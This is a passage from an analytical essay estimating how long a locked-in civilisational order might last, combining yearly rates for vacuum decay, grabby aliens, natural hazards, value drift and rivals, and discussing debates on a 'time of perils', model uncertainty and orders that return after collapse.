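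Human survival doesn't rule out a short lifetime for the vacuum, because nobody would be left to observe a decay that had already happened here. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date when the Earth formed. If catastrophes that sterilise whole regions of space were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, so such catastrophes must be rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite their result as an average of more than a billion years between catastrophes.

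At an average of one catastrophe per billion years, an order would have a 99.9% chance of lasting a million years but effectively no chance of lasting a trillion. We have to rely on particle physics to expect it to last longer. If someone assigns a 99% probability to a vacuum that is stable or nearly so, and 1% to the highest decay rate the bound allows, they should give an order about a 99% chance of escaping vacuum decay for a trillion years.

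### When aliens might arrive

A dominant institution could stop rivals on Earth from arming themselves, but an alien civilisation might already be stronger at first contact. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when that contact might happen. It begins with the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long, so most of the time in which life could evolve may still be to come.

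The evolution of a civilisation also seems to require several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet habitable for twice as long would be 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation. We should therefore expect most civilisations to appear around long-lived stars in the distant future.

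Hanson and colleagues suggest that few will get the chance, because "grabby" civilisations will have taken the space. Grabby civilisations expand in every direction at the same high speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. A civilisation like ours can evolve in a region only before they arrive.

The model has three parameters. The number of hard steps comes from the timing of events in the Earth's history, with six as the middle estimate. The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from treating our own date as typical of when they begin. We infer their speed from seeing none. If they expanded slowly, their regions should look huge in our sky. If they expanded at more than about half the speed of light, they would already have reached most places from which we could see them, so a civilisation at our stage would probably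 see nothing.

From these estimates, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the chance of contact is 1% within 19 million years, 25% within 488 million and 75% within 2.2 billion. A constant rate of about 1 in 1.7 billion per year fits all three figures closely. With twelve hard steps and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, the rate is about 1 in 630 million per year.

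These times assume that our descendants also expand at that speed and meet the aliens partway. If a locked-in order stayed near the Sun, aliens would take more than twice as long to reach it.

There may also be no aliens close enough to meet. In a 2022 extension of the model, the answer depends on a disputed question about how to reason from our own existence. If we should favour theories in which more observers like us exist, we will almost certainly encounter grabby civilisations. If we should instead treat ourselves as typical of the civilisations that exist, there is about an 85% chance that none will ever come within reach. The second result could reverse if planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

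Finnveden and colleagues cite this extension for their view that, on assumptions quite favourable to aliens, we probably will not even see another civilisation for billions of years. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill gives a rough 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out.

Contact adds very little risk over a million years on any of these views. Even at 1 in 630 million per year, the chance of meeting aliens in that time is about 0.16%. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) gives a reason the real figure might be higher. Species that make themselves conspicuous might tend to be destroyed by others, and the survivors might prefer to stay hidden. An order could then already have neighbours and discover them only after attracting their attention.

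### Whether an order could hold its territory

Contact would threaten the order only if the aliens could take, destroy or win over what it held. Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about this, and allow that civilisations might either fight when they meet or keep peaceful borders. Finnveden and colleagues think that if nobody can threaten occupied territory, each civilisation could stay locked in within its own territory. If invasion is possible, they find the outcome hard to predict. Kent's suggestion implies that attackers often win.

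A much older alien civilisation could have far more resources than a locked-in order, though not necessarily better weapons. If both sides had reached technological maturity, an extra hundred million years would have given the aliens little more to invent. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each grabby civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. With about 100 million stars in an average galaxy, even the lower figure comes to 10 trillion stars, a trillion times as many as an order with ten stars would have.

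Precautions that protect an order against internal threats could make it more vulnerable to aliens. Staying small reduces the danger from its own settlements but leaves it with fewer resources for defence. Halting research early limits value drift, but the order might then meet aliens with weapons it never invented.

No border would protect against a civilisation that could trigger vacuum decay. Hanson and colleagues mention this possibility, and their model can include it as a grabby civilisation that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

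### The end of usable energy

An order that nothing else destroyed would eventually run out of usable energy. To do work, machines need a difference in energy, such as the one between a hot star and the cold space around it. According to the second law of thermodynamics, these differences gradually even out. Once they were gone, the order could not compute, repair its hardware or correct errors in its records.

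The smallest stars can last about 20 trillion years, on the figures Hanson and colleagues use, which is much longer than the Sun will last. An order that moved to one would have 10,000 to 20,000 times as much time as complex life has left on Earth. It could last even longer by moving to younger stars or by storing fuel and using it slowly.

### Rates for one planet and for several stars

The rates in the table are illustrative and based partly on the published frequencies. For an order confined to Earth, we assume that 1 in 100 large asteroid impacts, flood basalts, and nearby supernovae or gamma-ray bursts would end it, as would 1 in 100,000 smaller supervolcanic eruptions. The second order has ten star systems, each able to rebuild the others. We assume that no impact or eruption could end it and that only 1 in 1,000 supernovae or gamma-ray bursts would.

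For both orders, I assume that aliens arrive at half the rate in the slower version of the grabby model, because neither order expands far, and that they win half the time. The figures for solar storms and unforeseen hazards are guesses.

| | Earth only | Ten star systems |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids and flood basalts | 1 in 500 million | Effectively 0 |
| Smaller supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 1.7 billion | Effectively 0 |
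| Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts | 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 60 billion |
| Solar storms and unforeseen hazards | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| Vacuum decay | Effectively 0 | Effectively 0 |
| Aliens | 1 in 7 billion | 1 in 7 billion |
| Total yearly rate | 1 in 78 million | 1 in 3.8 billion |
| Chance of lasting a million years | 98.7% | 99.97% |
| Chance of lasting a billion years | Effectively 0 | 77% |

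The guess about solar storms and unforeseen hazards accounts for more than three-quarters of the total for Earth. Someone who thought machines would do no better than people could use Ord's 1 in a million per year instead, which would give the Earth-bound order about a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

For the order with ten star systems, the total is more sensitive to vacuum decay. If decay happened as often as Tegmark and Bostrom's bound allows, the total would rise to about 1 in 790 million per year. The order's chance of lasting a billion years would then fall from 77% to 28%, and adding nearby star systems would not raise it.

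## Adding the rates together

An order lasts only as long as it survives every threat to it. If the threats are independent, its chance of surviving all of them is the product of its chances of surviving each one, and multiplying the survival formulas adds the rates:

S(t) = exp(−(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)t)

The four rates are for value drift, rivals, expansion into space, and natural events (including aliens). Their total is at least the largest rate and at most four times that rate, so the largest rate mostly determines how long the order lasts.

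The table applies this rule to three orders, using the illustrative low and high rates from the previous four sections.

The Earth order is a dominant institution that has stopped all research and never leaves the planet. It has a serious opportunity to drift only once every thousand years. Even if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its values each time, its drift rate would be only 1 in a million per year. The high estimate of its natural rate is Ord's estimate for humans.

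The ten-star order is a single institution that governs ten neighbouring star systems. Its high expansion rate is the chance that settlers leave without permission and the order cannot catch them, which counts as an ending here because the settlers could build a stronger rival. The high natural rate includes the highest rate of vacuum decay that Tegmark and Bostrom's bound allows.

The galactic order consists of 100 billion self-governing settlements, and if one falls, the others cannot retake it. The fall of one settlement would not end the order, so the order's columns show the rates and survival chances for a typical settlement. Every half-life is the time by which the chance of survival falls to 50%.

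| | Earth, low | Earth, high | Ten stars, low | Ten stars, high | Galaxy, low | Galaxy, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rivals | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Expansion | 0 | 0 | Effectively 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
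| Natural events | 1 in 78 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3.8 billion | 1 in 790 million | 1 in 3.8 billion | 1 in 790 million |
| Total yearly rate | 1 in 8.8 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9.9 million | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 2,500 |
| Half-life in years | 6.1 million | 3,400 | 6.8 million | 2,300 | 3.4 million | 1,700 |
| Chance of lasting a million years | 89% | Effectively 0 | 90% | Effectively 0 | 82% | Effectively 0 |
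| Chance of lasting a billion years | Effectively 0 | Effectively 0 | Effectively 0 | Effectively 0 | Effectively 0 | Effectively 0 |

Rivals contribute the most, or tie for the most, in every column. Eliminating drift would lengthen the ten-star order's low-rate half-life of 6.8 million years by only about 70,000 years. Halving the rate for rivals instead would almost double the half-life, to 13.5 million years.

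Cutting the low rate for rivals a thousandfold, to 1 in 10 billion, would give the ten-star order about a 26% chance of lasting a billion years. Drift would then make up nearly three-quarters of the remaining risk, and cutting the rate for rivals further would barely improve that chance.

### How the causes affect one another

Adding the rates counts some endings twice if the causes overlap. Suppose drift could end the ten-star order only by splitting the army, and the rate for rivals already included those splits. The correct high total would then be about 1 in 5,000 per year instead of 1 in 3,300. With four causes, double counting can make the total at most four times the true rate.

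Trade-offs can cause larger errors, because a measure that lowers one rate often raises another. Moving from Earth to ten star systems cuts the natural rate by about 1 in 80 million per year. If the move raised the yearly chance of an escape by more than that, it would shorten the order's expected life. The high escape rate in the table is 80 times that amount. An order worried about losing control might therefore do better to stay on Earth for hundreds of millions of years and leave only when the brightening Sun forced it to.

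That plan would fail if the order had halted research before it learned how to leave. The order could reduce this danger by developing spacecraft before it stopped research. If the research took 10,000 years, with a drift rate of 1 in 100,000 per year, the order would have about a 10% chance of losing its values in that time. It would face this risk only until the research stopped, whereas an order that never stopped research would continue to face it.

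Uniform software involves a similar trade-off. If every official and soldier ran the same program with the same goals, splits and secessions might become very rare. In the low case, splits, secessions and failures of shared software each contribute 1 in 50 million per year. Even if uniformity eliminated splits and secessions, the total would rise if software failures became more than three times as frequent.

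Uncertainties about different rates can also be correlated. Suppose someone gives a 60% probability to the low drift rate and 50% to the low rate for rivals, and assume for simplicity that the ten-star order's other two rates are low. The order then has a real chance of lasting a million years only if the rates for drift and rivals are both low.

| How the doubts are connected | Chance that both rates are low | Chance of lasting a million years |
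|---|---|---|
| Low drift is certain whenever the rate for rivals is low | 50% | 45% |
| The doubts are independent | 30% | 27% |
| The low rates coincide as rarely as possible | 10% | 9% |

The rates of value drift and takeover by rivals could be correlated, either positively or negatively. Better alignment methods could preserve both the founders' values and the army's loyalty, so the two rates would tend to be low together. But if those methods made AI systems perfectly obedient to whoever commanded them, a usurper could seize the army more easily. A low rate of drift would then tend to come with a high rate of takeover by rivals.

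### Whether risk falls after a dangerous period

The table treats an order as equally fragile in its first year and its millionth. Many writers expect the risk to humanity to change over time. The astronomer Carl Sagan, for example, thought that civilisations go through a "time of perils" when they first acquire powerful technology, and that the survivors become much safer.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this idea in *High risk, low reward*, arguing that it requires the dangerous period to be short. With a 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving two dangerous centuries is 64%. It falls to 11% for ten centuries and about 1 in 70,000 for fifty. Thorstad is writing about catastrophes that would destroy humanity or its potential, but the same arithmetic applies to a locked-in order.

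The later risk also has to be very low. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* gives an example in which the risk is 0.2229% per year for a century, or about 20% in total, and 0.01% per year after that. An order facing those risks would have about a 30% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Eliminating the risk in the first century would raise this to 37%, but halving the later risk would raise it to 49%. A safeguard that halved the risk for only the first five years would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the original 30%.

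Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds none convincing. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. He points out that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population each. Uniting everyone would therefore give those countries at most twenty times as many people to protect, which he thinks is far too small a change. If the risk to an order fell twentyfold from 1 in 5,000 per year, the order's half-life would be only about 69,000 years.

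He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model,

risk = δ × C^ε / H^β

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, doubling C while quadrupling H halves the risk. Under suitable conditions, a society that divides its resources in the best way has a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

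Thorstad objects that the worst dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety measures can be dangerous themselves. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. He also doubts that countries would spend enough, because each would rather let the others pay.

A dominant institution would avoid this last problem, since it would have nobody else to leave the expense to. But safety measures would still be dangerous, because a usurper could capture the asteroid defences. A stagnant order would also gain nothing more from Aschenbrenner's mechanism, because the risk stops changing once C and H do.

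The third reason is space settlement. Thorstad accepts that it would reduce natural risks, but points out that these are a tiny part of Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 total existential risk this century. He thinks an AI system able to control the Earth could probably also reach a few colonists on Mars. Settlements light-years apart might be safer, but building them would take too long to end a dangerous period soon. The table supports his point about natural risks, since moving from Earth to ten stars adds only about 12% to the half-life at the low rates, even if nobody escapes.

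In 2024, Rendall questioned Thorstad's doubts about space settlement and then published a broader reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some settlers might leave to avoid contact with everyone else, and a settlement that refused all messages would be hard to reach with hostile software or dangerous ideas. An order could send out loyal settlements of this kind as backups, but they would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and nobody could correct them if their values drifted.

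The broader reply is that a constant rate is often the wrong model. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. At that rate, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, which Rendall finds much too low. Some dangers recur every year, but others arise only once. Humanity might survive the arrival of superintelligent AI and never face that danger again, or such AI might turn out to be impossible.

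An order's chance of lasting depends on whether a risk occurs once or recurs. Suppose an order has a 30% chance of failing while it replaces its human officials with AI systems, and a 1 in a million chance per year of ending after that. It has a 70% chance of surviving the transition and then a 37% chance of lasting a million years, or about 26% overall. Treating the 30% as a risk that recurs every century would give it practically no chance of lasting even 10,000 years. But some inventions create a lasting danger, as nuclear weapons did, and treating that danger as a one-time risk would overstate the order's chance of lasting.

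Rendall also suggests that a benign superintelligent AI system with no rivals might neutralise the other risks, and gives a 5% or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called it a subjective judgement. Even 5% would be enough to reject a forecast that survival is practically impossible, but it would not make survival likely.

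Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of one body. That may be a serious gap in his argument about humanity's future. The possibility is less useful for estimating how long a locked-in order would last, because the order is itself the body that is supposed to remove the other risks. The order could still drift or be captured, and those risks already make up most of the total.

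### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it were, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure.

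Serious flaws are probably more common than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Even then, many flawed papers would not be retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

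Suppose someone gives a 5% probability to an overlooked cause that would end a locked-in order at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year. This adds 5 in a million per year to today's expected rate, about 50 times the low total for the ten-star order. Making the known causes rarer would hardly change the expected rate.

The effect on long-term survival is much smaller. There is a 95% chance that the overlooked cause doesn't exist, so the order's chance of lasting a million years falls only from 90% to about 86%. If the order survived for about 40,000 years, the overlooked cause would be so unlikely to exist that the known causes would contribute more to the expected rate.

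This reassurance holds only if the hidden cause was active from the start. Ord and colleagues describe a bug in the standard libraries of the programming language Java that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only when a program searched a very large list. Similarly, a flaw in an order's AI systems might cause no trouble for a million years, then appear when the systems' records grew beyond a certain size.

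Ord and colleagues judge an argument's reliability by considering its theory, model and calculations separately. The theory behind the low rates is that engineers could build AI systems that stay loyal to a fixed set of values. The model assumes constant rates for four independent causes, and the calculations are the sums in the table. If the theory, model and calculations had a 90%, 90% and 99% chance of being good enough, the whole argument would have about an 80% chance of being sound. If the order had a 10% chance of lasting a million years when the argument was unsound, its overall chance of lasting that long would be about 74% rather than 90%.

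The same correction raises extremely low estimates of survival. The high rates give an order effectively no chance of lasting a million years. If there were a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, and the order had the same 10% chance of surviving in that case, its overall chance would be about 2%.

A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%. But two estimates that both assume AI systems are loyal could both be wrong if that assumption is false, even if they use different mathematics. Long experiments with AI systems that train their own successors would provide more independent evidence than another theoretical estimate.

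### Orders that return after they end

An order could lose power and later regain it. Rebels might overthrow the government but leave its archives intact, and a later generation might use the archives to rebuild the order. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models similar collapses and recoveries of technological civilisations in ten scenarios over 1,000 years. It measures a civilisation's "duty cycle", the share of its lifespan in which it is technologically active.

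If an order ends at rate a and returns at rate b, the share of time it spends in power settles where endings balance returns:

share in power = b / (a + b)

If the order ends at an average rate of once per million years in power and returns at an average rate of ten times per million years out of power, it is in power 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. Each period in power lasts a million years on average, and each gap lasts 100,000. The order has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of ruling for ten million years without a break, but about a 91% chance of being in power on any given date that far ahead.

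The formula assumes that a return is always possible, but over the longest periods the rate of irreversible endings matters most. If there were also a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that made any later return impossible, such as the destruction of all the archives, the chance of being in power would fall to about 33% after ten million years and about 1 in 24,000 after a hundred million.

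A return does not always preserve the influence of the original founders. To tell whether it does, we have to compare the history in which they succeeded with one in which they failed, as in Tarsney's model.

If the founders had failed, the same order might have arisen anyway, perhaps because AI-run governments tend to converge on similar rules. Suppose it would have arisen at a rate of ten per million years, the same rate at which it returns after an ending. The founders' success would then raise the chance that the order is in power by an amount that halves every 63,000 years. The order would still be in power 91% of the time, but soon this would no longer be because the founders succeeded.

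If the lock-in would have arisen without the founders at a rate of only one per million years, the gap would take about 590,000 years to fall by half. If it could never have arisen without them, the gap would settle at 91 percentage points for as long as returns remained possible. A return preserves the founders' influence best when it depends on something they left behind that nobody else would have produced, such as an archived constitution or a stored copy of the first AI system.

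Tarsney also notes that an early choice can have a lasting effect without creating a lasting state. If a society's values change at random, equally likely to improve or worsen at each step, a single early improvement raises their expected quality by one step at every later date. The founders of an order that drifted this way could still have influenced the distant future, although nobody could recognise their values in it.

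### Common mistakes in these estimates

- Treating feasibility as probability. Finnveden and colleagues give at least a 20% probability that a trillion-year society is feasible. If somebody had a 10% chance of building one in that case, and it then had a 90% chance of lasting, the overall probability would be 1.8%.
- Adding probabilities instead of rates. If one cause has a 60% chance of ending an order within a million years and an independent cause has a 50% chance, the combined chance is not 110%. The order has a 40% chance of surviving one and a 50% chance of surviving the other, so it has a 20% chance of surviving both.
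- Confusing centuries with years. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural risk covers a century. Reading it as a yearly rate would reduce an order's chance of surviving natural risks for a million years from about 37% to practically nothing.
- Adding a historical rate to a list of causes. The rate at which past states ended already includes their invasions, revolts and disasters. It can serve as an alternative to the total in the table, but adding it to that total would count the same dangers twice.
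- Overlooking how much a modest-sounding forecast assumes. A 1% chance of lasting a billion years sounds cautious. At a constant rate, it requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 217 million, far below any total in the table.
- Reading a half-life as a predicted date. At its low rate, the Earth order has a half-life of 6.1 million years. It also has a 10% chance of ending within about 930,000 years and a 10% chance of lasting more than 20 million.
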